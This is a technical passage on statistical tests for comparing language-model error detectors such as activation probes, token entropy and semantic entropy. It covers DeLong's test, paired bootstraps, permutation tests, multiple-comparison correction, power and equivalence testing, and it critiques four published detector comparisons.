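Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that statisticians still use. They wrote it for radiologists who rate scans of diseased and healthy patients, but it applies equally to wrong and right answers. For an AUROC of *A*, with *m* wrong answers and *n* right ones,

SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*)}

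*Q*₁ is the chance that two random wrong answers both outscore one random right answer, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random wrong answer outscores two random right ones. The formula needs these terms because the 210,000 pairs are not independent. For example, a wrong answer with a very low score loses nearly all of its 700 comparisons.

The team can count *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ in its data or approximate them from the AUROC:

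*Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*)

The approximation assumes that the scores follow a particular distribution (the negative exponential), but Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions give nearly the same standard error. For the probe, *Q*₁ is 0.639 and *Q*₂ is 0.684, so

SE = √[(0.17 + 9.25 + 52.56) / 210,000] = 0.017

The same calculation for token entropy gives a standard error of 0.018. The 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors each way, run from 0.746 to 0.814 for the probe and from 0.715 to 0.785 for entropy.

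### Why overlapping intervals settle nothing

These two intervals overlap a good deal, but the gap may still be real. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two standard errors, the standard error of the gap is

√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples. It is usually positive when both detectors score the same answers. A sample with many hard-to-detect errors lowers both AUROCs, so the gap between them changes less than either one does.

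| Correlation *r* | SE of the gap | *z* (gap / SE) | Two-sided *p* | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 1.2 | 0.23 | −0.019 to 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 1.7 | 0.09 | −0.004 to 0.064 |
| 0.8 | 0.011 | 2.7 | 0.007 | 0.008 to 0.052 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the detectors were equally good. The separate intervals are identical in all three rows, so the team can't use them to work out which row it is in. The gap is significant at the usual 5% level when *r* exceeds about 0.62. Separate intervals are conclusive only when they don't overlap, because the gap is then significant whatever the correlation.

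*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) introduced this correction for radiology, with a table for converting the correlation between two sets of ratings into *r*. According to *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a page by the statistics software maker MedCalc, leaving the correlation out inflates the standard error and makes the test too cautious. The team needs both scores for every answer, because *r* can't be computed from published AUROCs and their separate intervals.

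### DeLong's test

The most common paired test comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It estimates the standard error of the gap directly from the data:

1. For each wrong answer, compute the share of right answers that it outscores, with ties counting half. Do this for both detectors and subtract.
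2. For each right answer, compute the share of wrong answers that outscore it. Again, do this for both detectors and subtract.
3. Divide the variance of the first set of differences by *m* and the variance of the second by *n*. The sum is the variance of the gap.
4. Divide the gap by the square root of that sum to get *z*.

As an example, take the three wrong and four right answers that gave an AUROC of 0.79 by hand, and add a second detector.

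| Answer | Detector 1: score, share | Detector 2: score, share | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9, 1.00 | 0.8, 1.00 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.6, 0.75 | 0.2, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.4, 0.625 | 0.5, 0.75 | −0.125 |
| Right | 0.7, 0.33 | 0.6, 0.33 | 0 |
| Right | 0.4, 0.83 | 0.3, 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Right | 0.3, 1.00 | 0.1, 1.00 | 0 |
| Right | 0.1, 1.00 | 0.4, 0.67 | 0.33 |

The differences average 0.125 for both the wrong and the right answers, which is the gap between the two AUROCs, 0.792 and 0.667. The variances are 0.109 and 0.025, so the standard error is √(0.109/3 + 0.025/4) = 0.21 and *z* is 0.6. Seven answers are far too few for a real test, but the calculation is the same for 1,000.

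The null hypothesis is that the two detectors have the same AUROC over all the questions the sample represents. The test assumes that the answers are independent, that both classes are large enough for the gap between the two AUROCs to follow a normal distribution, and that nobody has fitted or tuned either detector on the test answers. The test works well when these assumptions hold. In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) simulated pairs of equally good classifiers 20,000 times, and the test reported a difference in close to 5% of cases, even with only 50 examples in each class.

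### The paired bootstrap

A bootstrap imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the one the team has. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, describe a version in their software package for the R language:

1. Draw 1,000 answers from the test set with replacement. Each answer keeps its grade and both of its scores.
2. Compute both AUROCs on this new sample and subtract.
3. Repeat at least 2,000 times.
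4. Use the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error of the gap, and divide the observed gap by it to get *z*.

The team can also report the middle 95% of the differences as an interval. The test is paired because step 1 keeps both scores for each answer together. Resampling the answers separately for each detector would lose the correlation, as in the first row of the table above.

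For AUROC, a bootstrap test has nearly the same null hypothesis and assumptions as DeLong's test, and Robin and colleagues found that the two agree closely. The bootstrap is slower, but it also works for measures that DeLong's formula doesn't cover, such as partial AUROC. In their experience, 2,000 repetitions are enough to get only the first significant digit of a confidence interval reliably, and getting the second takes about 10,000.

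### Swapping the detectors' ranks

A permutation test asks how large the gap would be if it made no difference which detector had produced which score:

1. Replace each detector's scores with their ranks from 1 to 1,000, because probe scores and entropies are on different scales.
2. For each answer, flip a coin. On heads, swap the two detectors' ranks for that answer.
3. Rank each column again, breaking any ties at random, and compute the gap.
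4. Repeat 10,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of repetitions whose gap is at least as large as the observed one in either direction, with the observed gap itself counted as one more repetition.

The permutation test requires independent answers but doesn't assume a normal distribution. Its null hypothesis is that the two detectors are interchangeable on every kind of answer, which is stricter than equal AUROCs. For example, the invented semantic entropy scores and the probe both have an AUROC of 0.78, but their risk-coverage curves are very different because of the 400 answers tied at zero. The permutation test's null hypothesis is therefore false for this pair, even though DeLong's null hypothesis of equal AUROCs is true.

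A version by Venkatraman and Begg, which pROC includes, tests for such differences by measuring the total area between the two curves instead of the gap in AUROC. Robin and colleagues applied it to 141 patients with a brain haemorrhage, comparing a clinical scale with a blood protein as predictors of a poor outcome. They wanted few false alarms, so they compared the areas under the part of each curve where at most 10% of the patients who recovered well would be flagged. These were nearly equal, at 3.1% and 3.0% out of a possible 10% (*p* = 0.8). The test on the whole curves gave *p* = 0.004 because it picked up a real difference that was irrelevant to their purpose. The scale did much better in the range where a predictor catches at least 90% of the poor outcomes.

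Shuffling the grades among the answers tests only whether a detector beats chance. After a shuffle, the grades are unrelated to the scores, so both detectors' AUROCs average 0.5, with a standard error of 0.02. The probe's actual AUROC is 14 of these standard errors above 0.5 and token entropy's is about 12.5, so both beat chance, but this doesn't show which is better. Comparing the observed gap with the gaps after shuffling doesn't show it either, because the shuffled gaps are between two detectors that do no better than chance, and their spread can differ from the spread for two good detectors.

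### Tests on cross-validation folds

Suppose the team had used ten-fold cross-validation instead of a separate test set. It would have ten AUROCs for each detector and might run a paired *t*-test on the ten differences. That test assumes the differences are independent, but any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their examples, and each test fold is also in the training sets used when the other nine folds are tested.

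Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, reviewed 210 studies from high-impact journals that had tested differences between cross-validated models. In 204 of them, the test did not account for this dependence. To measure the effect, they took two copies of a dataset and independently scrambled the same share of labels in each, so that models trained on the two copies were equally good on average. A valid test would find a difference 5% of the time. The paired *t*-test and the similar Wilcoxon test found one about 19% of the time with one round of ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time when the cross-validation was repeated 30 times. For DeLong's test on the individual scores from all the folds, the rates were 21% and 77% on the dataset where they tried it.

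Repetition makes things worse because a finite dataset nearly always favours one model slightly. Each repetition finds the same slight advantage, and the test counts it as fresh evidence. A standard fix, the corrected resampled *t*-test, replaces the usual variance of the mean, *s*²/*J*, with

*s*² × (1/*J* + test size / training size)

where *J* is the number of differences and *s*² is their variance. For ten folds, this makes the standard error 1.45 times as large. For 30 repetitions of ten folds, it makes it almost six times as large, and further repetitions hardly reduce it.

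The correction assumes a particular correlation between folds. In one of Zeng and colleagues' two sets of simulations, it still produced too many false positives in 44% of the ten-fold scenarios. They propose a test called SHARP, which repeatedly splits the data in half at random and cross-validates within each half. The halves share no examples, so the test can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. SHARP performed best in their own simulations, but it trains each model on half as much data. They also note that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false, since a large difference may still be significant under a valid test.

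The team can avoid the problem because it has 1,000 answers that neither detector has seen.

### Entropy against entropy plus probe

The most important comparison for deployment is between a regression on token entropy alone and one on entropy plus the probe's score. These models are nested, meaning the smaller one is the larger one with the weight on the probe's score set to zero. DeLong's test is invalid if the team compares the models' AUROCs on the same answers it used to fit them. Adding the probe's score tends to raise the AUROC on those answers even when the score is useless, and the difference in AUROC doesn't follow a normal distribution under the null hypothesis.

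*One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* points to serious problems with this use of the test and recommends testing the new predictor inside the regression instead. To do this with a likelihood ratio test, the team would fit both regressions, double the difference between their log-likelihoods and call the probe's contribution significant if the result exceeds 3.84. The probe's scores must still come from answers it wasn't trained on.

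Chen and colleagues blame the misuse of DeLong's test rather than AUROC itself. In simulations that misused the test this way, it detected far fewer real improvements than the other tests did. They also found that the likelihood ratio test gives more false positives in small samples. When a useless predictor was added to 15 existing ones, the test gave a false positive 10% of the time with 90 examples and about 5.5% of the time with 960.

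A likelihood ratio test checks whether the probe would add any information given unlimited training data. DeLong's test, applied to two frozen regressions on held-out answers, checks whether those regressions differ in AUROC. Because the team will deploy a particular regression, it should fit both on its other graded answers and run DeLong's test on the 1,000 it set aside.

### Resampling the wrong unit

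All three paired tests assume that the answers are independent. If the 1,000 questions were 250 facts in four wordings each, and the grades and scores were the same for every wording, there would be only 250 independent answers. The true standard error of the gap would be twice the calculated one, and a *z* of 2.7 would fall to 1.35. Resampling facts instead of answers, with all four wordings of a fact kept together, corrects this. A permutation test should swap the ranks for all four wordings or for none.

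Training adds another source of variation when the claim is about a method and not one trained detector. Terven and colleagues trained each of their systems with three random seeds, and their bootstrap resampled the seeds as well as the 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Making the training reward depend on the required confidence changed utility by 0.051, 0.075 and −0.019 for the three seeds. The average gain was 0.036, but its 99% interval includes zero, running from −0.022 to 0.084. Their separately trained judge had a smaller average gain over the calibrated P(True), 0.018, but the gain was between 0.016 and 0.020 for every seed, which helps to explain why its interval excludes zero. They acknowledge that three seeds are very few.

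For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models, so adding questions doesn't help if the team has tested only one. If two detectors were equally good, the chance that one would beat the other on all of five models is 2 × ½⁵ = 6%, so a probe that wins on all five isn't significantly better at the 5% level. With six models the chance is 3%. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues advise a formal test across datasets only when there are more than five, warn that it has little power with fewer than ten, and suggest checking smaller collections informally for consistency.

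### Reading a table of eighteen *p*-values

Gabriel and Wang tested whether first-token entropy's lead over sampling could be due to chance. They used a paired bootstrap with 1,000 resamples for each of the six combinations of model and dataset. Each one-sided *p*-value is the share of resamples in which sampling did at least as well as first-token entropy.

| Dataset and model | Against full-text agreement | Against agreement by meaning | Against first-word agreement |
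|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama | 0.018 | 0.082 | <0.001 |
| PopQA, Mistral | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| PopQA, Qwen | 0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.025 | 0.105 | <0.001 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.301 | 0.416 | <0.001 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.153 | 0.014 | <0.001 |

Thirteen of the 18 values are below 0.05. But if first-token entropy were no better than any baseline, 18 independent tests would still produce at least one such value 60% of the time. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, even when the tests are related:

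1. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17, the next with 0.05/16, and so on.
3. Stop at the first value that is above its limit. Only the values before it count as significant.

The eight p-values below 0.001 are all under their limits. The ninth is 0.001, which is below its limit of 0.05/10 = 0.005. The tenth is 0.008, above its limit of 0.05/9 = 0.0056, so the procedure stops with nine significant results. Six of them are against first-word agreement, the weakest of the agreement scores. The other three are all on PopQA, two against full-text agreement and one against agreement by meaning. On TriviaQA, no lead over these two stronger baselines remains significant.

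The result depends on which tests are grouped together. If Gabriel and Wang had planned only the six comparisons with agreement by meaning, the limits would start at 0.05/6, and two of the six would pass instead of one. The value of 0.008 also comes from only eight of 1,000 resamples. That count has a standard error of about three, so running the bootstrap again could move the value below 0.0056. This would be much less likely with 10,000 resamples.

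The table also leaves out stated confidence, the only baseline that beat first-token entropy anywhere. Gabriel and Wang claim only that their score matches agreement by meaning, a more cautious conclusion than the 13 significant values would suggest.

One planned test can avoid most of these difficulties. First-token entropy has an average AUROC 0.027 higher than agreement by meaning. Because all three models answered the same questions, a bootstrap could resample questions within each dataset, keep the three models' answers to each question together, and compute the average difference each time. That would give a single *p*-value that needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Terven and colleagues instead named five comparisons in advance and gave each a 99% interval, so that the chance of any false positive was about 5%.

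A one-sided test is reasonable if the team chose the direction beforehand and would treat a large lead for entropy the same as no difference. If the team instead looks at which detector is ahead and then tests only in that direction, two equally good detectors will appear to differ 10% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, the team's gap has a two-sided *p* of 0.09 and a one-sided *p* of 0.044. Doubling every *p*-value in Gabriel and Wang's table to make the tests two-sided leaves the same nine results significant after Holm's correction.

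### How many wrong answers the team needs

The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on the size of the smaller class. The table applies Hanley and McNeil's formula to several test sets, with a correlation of 0.5 between the AUROCs of the probe and entropy.

| Wrong answers | Right answers | SE of the probe's AUROC | SE of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 300 | 700 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
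| 100 | 900 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| 40 | 960 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 40 | 9,960 | 0.043 | 0.044 |

In the last row, 9,000 extra right answers hardly improve the precision, because there are still only 40 wrong answers to rank. Testing detectors on more accurate models therefore requires much larger test sets. A team can grade fewer answers if it includes more wrong ones without selecting them by either detector's score, for instance by adding harder questions, but its results will then describe a harder mix of questions. Precision is limited in the same way when right answers are the rare class, as in the laptop-model audit, where the models gave only 5 and 12 right answers.

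Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size. To detect a true gap of 0.03 with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the standard error has to be at most 0.03/(1.96 + 0.84) = 0.0107. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so

questions needed = 1,000 × (SE with 1,000 questions / 0.0107)²

| Correlation | Power with 1,000 questions | Questions needed for 80% power | Wrong answers among them |
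|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 5,400 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2,700 | 810 |
| 0.8 | 77% | 1,100 | 320 |

The team can estimate the correlation from the answers in its selection set before deciding how many test questions to grade. Hanley and McNeil include a table of sample sizes, but it assumes one-sided tests and a separate set of cases for each detector. They warn that it is unsuitable when both detectors score the same cases.

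Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.5, an observed gap must exceed 0.034 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.03, every significant lead for the probe will be larger than the true gap. If researchers published only their significant gains, the published gains from many small tests would be too large for the same reason.

### Showing that two detectors are about equal

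A gap that isn't significant may still be large. At a correlation of 0.5, the team's interval runs from −0.004 to 0.064, so the probe could be slightly worse than entropy or ahead by twice the observed gap. Terven and colleagues say that their inconclusive comparisons don't show that the methods are equivalent.

To claim that two detectors are about equal, the team has to choose a margin in advance, such as 0.02, below which it would regard a gap as unimportant. An equivalence test then has two null hypotheses, that the gap is 0.02 or more in the probe's favour and that it is 0.02 or more in entropy's favour. The team tests each with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If it rejects both, it can conclude that the detectors are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02.

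Suppose first-token entropy scored 0.775 on the team's questions, compared with the probe's 0.78, and the correlation was 0.8. With 1,000 questions, the 90% interval for the gap would run from −0.013 to 0.023. The gap wouldn't be significant, but the team couldn't claim equivalence either. With 2,000 questions and the same AUROCs, the interval would run from −0.008 to 0.018, which is inside the margin.

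Often the only question is whether a score that takes less compute is much worse than one that takes more. Analyse-it's *Difference in area under curve (AUC)*, another software manual, lists non-inferiority as a third hypothesis besides equality and equivalence. The first score is non-inferior if it is as good as the second, better, or worse by less than the margin.

A non-inferiority test suits first-token entropy because it needs only one answer, while agreement by meaning needs eleven. The published gaps and *p*-values allow a rough version of this test. For Llama on TriviaQA, first-token entropy leads by 0.016, and the one-sided *p* of 0.105 corresponds to a *z* of 1.25, so the standard error is about 0.013. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the lead is then 0.016 − 1.645 × 0.013 = −0.005, well within a margin of 0.02. The bound is about −0.002 for Llama on PopQA. For Mistral on TriviaQA,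 it is about −0.02, which is too close to the margin to judge given the rounding in the published figures. Overall, these bounds are stronger evidence for Gabriel and Wang's claim of a match than the non-significant results alone.

The same margin can help judge whether a significant gap is large enough to matter. At a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the probe's lead over token entropy starts at 0.008, so the lead is clearly above zero. But if the team had decided that only a lead of at least 0.02 would justify using the probe, its data would not yet establish a lead that large.

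### Differences in AURC and in selective risk

The team should also test the difference in selective risk at the coverage it will use. The paired bootstrap stays the same, except that step 2 computes the new measure for both detectors. For AURC, this means computing the area under each detector's risk-coverage curve in every resample and taking the difference. E-AURC needs no separate test, and neither does AUGRC if the number of wrong answers stays fixed.

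By default, pROC keeps the numbers of wrong and right answers the same in every resample. This works for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the error rate. For AURC and selective risk, which do, the team should draw from all 1,000 answers together, so that the error rate varies as it would in new samples.

For risk at 80% coverage, each resample needs its own thresholds, set so that both detectors withhold a fifth of the answers. Only the answers that one detector withholds and the other gives affect the difference. The probe withholds 120 wrong answers and token entropy withholds 110, and how convincing that is depends on the overlap between them:

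| Withheld by | Case 1: answers, wrong | Case 2: answers, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 150, 95 | 190, 110 |
| Only the probe | 50, 25 | 10, 10 |
| Only token entropy | 50, 15 | 10, 0 |

Each detector's selective risk is the same in both cases. In case 1, the detectors disagree about 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. If those 100 answers were divided between the detectors at random, 50 each, the wrong ones would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 7% of the time. In case 2, all ten wrong answers that the detectors disagree about go to the probe, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 100,000 times. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, which amounts to the permutation test at a single coverage.

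The deployed system will use fixed thresholds, and its coverage will vary from sample to sample. The team should therefore keep both thresholds frozen in every resample and compare coverage as well as risk, or combine the two in a utility. Utility has the advantage of being defined even when a system withholds every answer. At the stricter of Terven and colleagues' two thresholds, the calibrated P(True) filter let through only two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers, both right, and one of 500 NQ-Open answers, which was wrong. Its selective risk was therefore 0% on TriviaQA and 100% on NQ-Open. Many bootstrap samples of the 500 NQ-Open questions would omit that single answer, leaving selective risk undefined.

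## Four published comparisons, checked step by step

Four studies from 2026 compare failure detectors with standard uncertainty measures, and their main results seem to conflict. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues) reports that a model's confidence in its answer beats a probe on all but the smallest models. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari) reports that a score built from a probe beats confidence. Phillips and colleagues recommend combining a probe with entropy. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that self-consistency is close to useless on answers that a model gives with near-certainty. The studies differ in almost every design choice that can affect such a comparison.

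| | Roy and colleagues | Ravulapalli and colleagues | Phillips and colleagues | *The Alignment Paradox* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Exact match | One right word from a fixed list | Judge model | Match with a list of accepted names |
| Baselines | Answer confidence | Confidence, entropy, self-consistency | Answer confidence, semantic entropy, semantic entropy probe | Compares such measures with one another |
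| Labelled examples for the detector | About 400 per fold | 400 | 700 | None |
| Split | Five folds, best layer and position reported | Fit, select, test | Fit, calibrate, test | No fitted detector |
| Test of the detector's lead | None | Bootstrap over models | No paired test | None |
| Operating point | None | None | Risk-coverage curves and target risks | Accuracy at 80% and 70% coverage |

### Answer confidence against a probe

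Roy and colleagues tested seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 TriviaQA questions. All but one were base models, trained only to continue text. The researchers saved the activations at five positions, from the last token of the prompt (position 0) to the fourth token of the answer. They reduced the activations to the directions along which they varied most, then fitted a logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. The baseline was the probability of the answer, normalised for length.

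| Model | Probe, best position | Probe, position 0 | Answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.481 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.631 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.663 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.658 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.603 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.630 | 0.752 |

Confidence has the higher AUROC on all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The comparison favoured the probe, which was trained on labelled answers and whose result in the first column is from the best layer and position. Confidence used no labels and had nothing to tune, so a fairer protocol would probably have widened its lead.

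A better probe might have closed some of the gaps. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network raised the AUROC by at most about 0.012, and combining activations from several layers raised it by at most 0.008. If those gains added up, they would almost close the gaps on Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, but the probe would still be far behind on the two largest models.

The paper's largest gap, for Pythia-6.9B, is 0.157 in the abstract but 0.101 in the table. The table is the safer source, since its value matches the difference between the two AUROCs beside it. The abstract's figure is exactly the gap between confidence and the probe at position 4, which scored 0.604, so it may come from an earlier version of the comparison. An earlier version of that comparison wouldn't explain why the gap for Qwen is also different, at 0.087 in the text and 0.081 in the table.

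The number of questions is also uncertain. The table gives Pythia-1.4B's accuracy as 33.3%, which is impossible with 500 questions because 166 correct answers would be 33.2% and 167 would be 33.4%. It matches 184 correct answers out of 552, and the other six accuracies also fit 552 questions. The table therefore seems to include the 52 easier questions that the researchers say they left out of the main analysis. If the AUROCs include them too, some of each method's success may come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

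Roy and colleagues did not test whether confidence's lead could be due to chance. Hanley and McNeil's formula allows a rough check. With 500 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUROCs, the gaps on Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B are more than three standard errors, and the other three gaps are between 1 and 1.5. So the lead is convincing on the two largest models but only suggestive on the rest. The paper also defines a token-entropy baseline but reports no results for it, and it doesn't measure selective risk at any coverage.

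### Flagging an error before the answer exists

Roy and colleagues conclude that the probe's remaining advantage is timing. A probe at position 0 can flag a question before the model writes anything, while answer confidence can be measured only after the model answers. In models with at least 410 million parameters, the position-0 probe has an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.66, so the early warning is weak.

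They also argue that the signal is strongest at position 0 in some of the larger models. From position 0 to position 4, the AUROC falls from 0.663 to 0.580 on Pythia-1.4B (*p* = 0.012) and from 0.630 to 0.601 on Qwen2.5-7B (*p* = 0.038). Neither result survives Holm's correction, although they say the first would. They ran seven tests, so the smallest *p*-value would have to be below 0.05/7 = 0.007. They also used paired *t*-tests on five cross-validation folds, which tend to give *p*-values that are too small. Pythia-1.4B's best AUROC of 0.726 is hard to reconcile with a peak of 0.663 at position 0, unless the two tables use different layers or questions.

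Whether the signal later fades matters little to a system that has to decide before answering. It needs to know whether the probe beats the other scores available at that moment, and there are more of these than the paper allows. A model produces its first token in three steps:

1. It processes the prompt, which gives the activations at position 0.
2. Its last layer turns them into a probability for every possible first token.
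3. It picks a token.

First-token entropy is available after step 2, before the model has written anything, so it is a counterexample to the claim that output-based methods cannot work this early. The claim does hold for confidence averaged over a whole answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues compute all their baselines from the probabilities at the end of the question. Gabriel and Wang's version of first-token entropy did well on short factual answers, although a model that opens with "Answer:" has to write that before it reaches the useful token. A classifier that reads only the question can also run before the model answers. Roy and colleagues did not compare their position-0 probe with first-token entropy or with a question-only classifier.

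Phillips and colleagues' probe also reads the last token before the answer, and it did much better against answer confidence. These are average AUROCs over their four models. BioASQ has biomedical questions, and MedicalQA has open-ended versions of medical exam questions.

| Dataset | Probe before the answer | Averaged log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.801 | 0.646 |
| BioASQ | 0.721 | 0.662 |
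| MedicalQA | 0.659 | 0.622 |

Without seeing the answer, the probe beat confidence in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, Roy and colleagues found the opposite with a very similar baseline.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Phillips and colleagues used a judge model instead of exact match and trained their probe on 700 answers instead of about 400. Confidence is also much more informative for some of their models than for others. On TriviaQA, confidence scored 0.504 for Gemma, no better than guessing, but 0.783 for Ministral, beating the probe's 0.750. Instruction tuning may have made confidence less informative in some of these models, but Qwen2.5-7B was also instruction-tuned, and confidence beat the probe on it. Neither study supports a general rule, so a team has to measure both scores on its own model.

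An early flag is more useful when answers are long or appear on the screen as the model writes them. If answers are only a few words long, the system can write the whole answer, score it and withhold it before the user sees anything. An early flag could also trigger a document search before the model answers, as Roy and colleagues suggest.

### When a probe and the model disagree

Ravulapalli and colleagues built a synthetic task in which the right answer is always in the prompt. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, as in "baker: polish" and "pilot: fold" (invented examples). After the pairs, the prompt has 64 random tokens and then a question about one of the nouns. The model's answer is the action word, from a list of up to 25, that scores highest at the end of the question. Grading is therefore exact and needs no judge to interpret the wording of an answer.

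Their probe doesn't predict whether the model is wrong. It predicts the right action word, so it has an answer of its own and a probability *q* for that answer. The signed disagreement score compares the two answers. The paper gives it in the direction of confidence, and with the sign reversed, so that higher means more likely wrong, it is

- −*q* if the probe and the model give the same answer
- +*q* if they give different answers

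| Probe's answer | *q* | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| polish | 0.9 | polish | −0.9 |
| polish | 0.4 | polish | −0.4 |
| polish | 0.4 | fold | 0.4 |
| polish | 0.9 | fold | 0.9 |

When the probe is confident, disagreement with the model is strong evidence of an error, and agreement is strong evidence against one. The value of *q* alone can't distinguish these cases, since it is 0.9 in both the first and last rows. This explains why the probe's raw confidence had an AUROC only 0.003 higher than the model's own confidence (95% interval −0.017 to 0.024), even though it came from the same probe.

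The researchers tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, three times each with different random seeds. Each run had 600 trials. They fitted probes on 200, used another 200 to choose the layer, refitted the chosen probe on all 400 and tested it on the last 200.

| Baseline | Mean gain in AUROC | 95% interval | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence (gap between its two highest scores) | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 | 13 of 16 |
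| Self-consistency, 16 samples | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 | 12 of 16 |
| Entropy | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 | 9 of 16 |

The headline gain of 0.079 is measured against the weakest of the three baselines. Entropy, which needs no probe or labels, beats the model's confidence by 0.054 on average. The disagreement score's lead over entropy could be due to chance.

The lead over self-consistency is also weaker evidence than it would be on ordinary questions. Each answer here is a single word, and the model's probabilities for all the words are known exactly, so drawing 16 samples only gives a noisy estimate of the largest probability. Sampling is more useful for free text, which the study doesn't test.

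The probe was trained on 400 trials labeled with the right answer, while the baselines had no training data. The comparison with the probe's raw confidence doesn't control for this difference, because *q* measures confidence in the probe's own answer and wasn't trained to predict the model's errors. A fairer baseline would use the same 400 trials. For instance, a classifier could learn to predict the right action word from the model's scores for those words, then produce its own disagreement score. If the probe still outperformed this baseline, its advantage would have to come from the activations.

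For some models, the probe is better at the task than the model itself. Pythia-1.4B gets 26% of the trials right, and its probe gives the right word on 64% of the trials that the model gets wrong, so the probe is right on at least 0.74 × 0.64 = 47% of all trials. The score then works by checking a weak solver against a stronger one, much like the cross-model disagreement of Hamidieh and colleagues.

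The score's performance depends heavily on how often the probe is right when the model is wrong. On the four models where the probe was right on more than half of the model's errors, the score beat entropy by 0.106 to 0.205. On the three where it was right on less than 14% of them, the score trailed entropy by 0.116 to 0.133. If a probe is often wrong, its disagreement with the model means little. A team could measure the probe's accuracy on the model's errors in its selection set before deciding whether to use the score.

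The rest of the design is the most careful of the four studies. The best layer changed with the random seed on 10 of the 16 models, so choosing it on the test trials could have inflated the results. Because the pairings are random in every trial, the probe cannot succeed by learning which nouns are hard. The researchers also kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. On 15 of the 16 models, the probe's answer followed the noun more often than a rule based on the words present or their order could.

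The intervals come from resampling models rather than trials, which suits a claim about models in general. But 10 of the 16 models belong to the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. If models in the same family behave alike, the comparison has fewer than 16 independent results and the intervals are too narrow.

The researchers also froze the probes of six models and changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of filler. The score still beat confidence by an average of 0.100 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136). With two changes at once, it trailed confidence on one model, OLMoE, by 0.081 and 0.149. The researchers report no comparison with entropy under these changes, so it isn't clear that the probe transfers better than the strongest baseline. They also don't report coverage or selective risk.

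The team in the running example couldn't use this method directly, because the team's questions have free-text answers and a probe would have no fixed list of answers to choose from.

### Adding a probe to semantic entropy

Semantic entropy did better than the probe on some models and worse on others, so Phillips and colleagues combined the two scores with a logistic regression. The table shows the difference in AUROC between the combined score and semantic entropy alone on all three datasets.

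| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.021 | −0.035 | −0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.066 | +0.005 | +0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.033 | −0.016 | +0.088 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.027 | −0.020 | −0.144 |

Adding the probe to semantic entropy beat semantic entropy alone in only 5 of these 12 cases, with an average change of −0.005, although the paper describes the improvements over entropy methods as consistent. The combination did beat the probe alone in all 12 cases, by 0.031 on average.

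The likely cause is that the combination was fitted on the same 700 answers used to train the probe, so it gives the probe too much weight. On MedicalQA with Ministral, semantic entropy scored 0.772 and the probe 0.569, but the combination scored 0.628, much closer to the probe's score.

Phillips and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call it a mild optimistic bias, which strong regularisation reduces but doesn't remove. The bias affects the training scores. The test answers are separate, so the published AUROCs probably understate how well the combination could perform. The remedy is to train the probe on four-fifths of the examples and score the other fifth, repeating until every example has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it, and then fit the combination on those scores.

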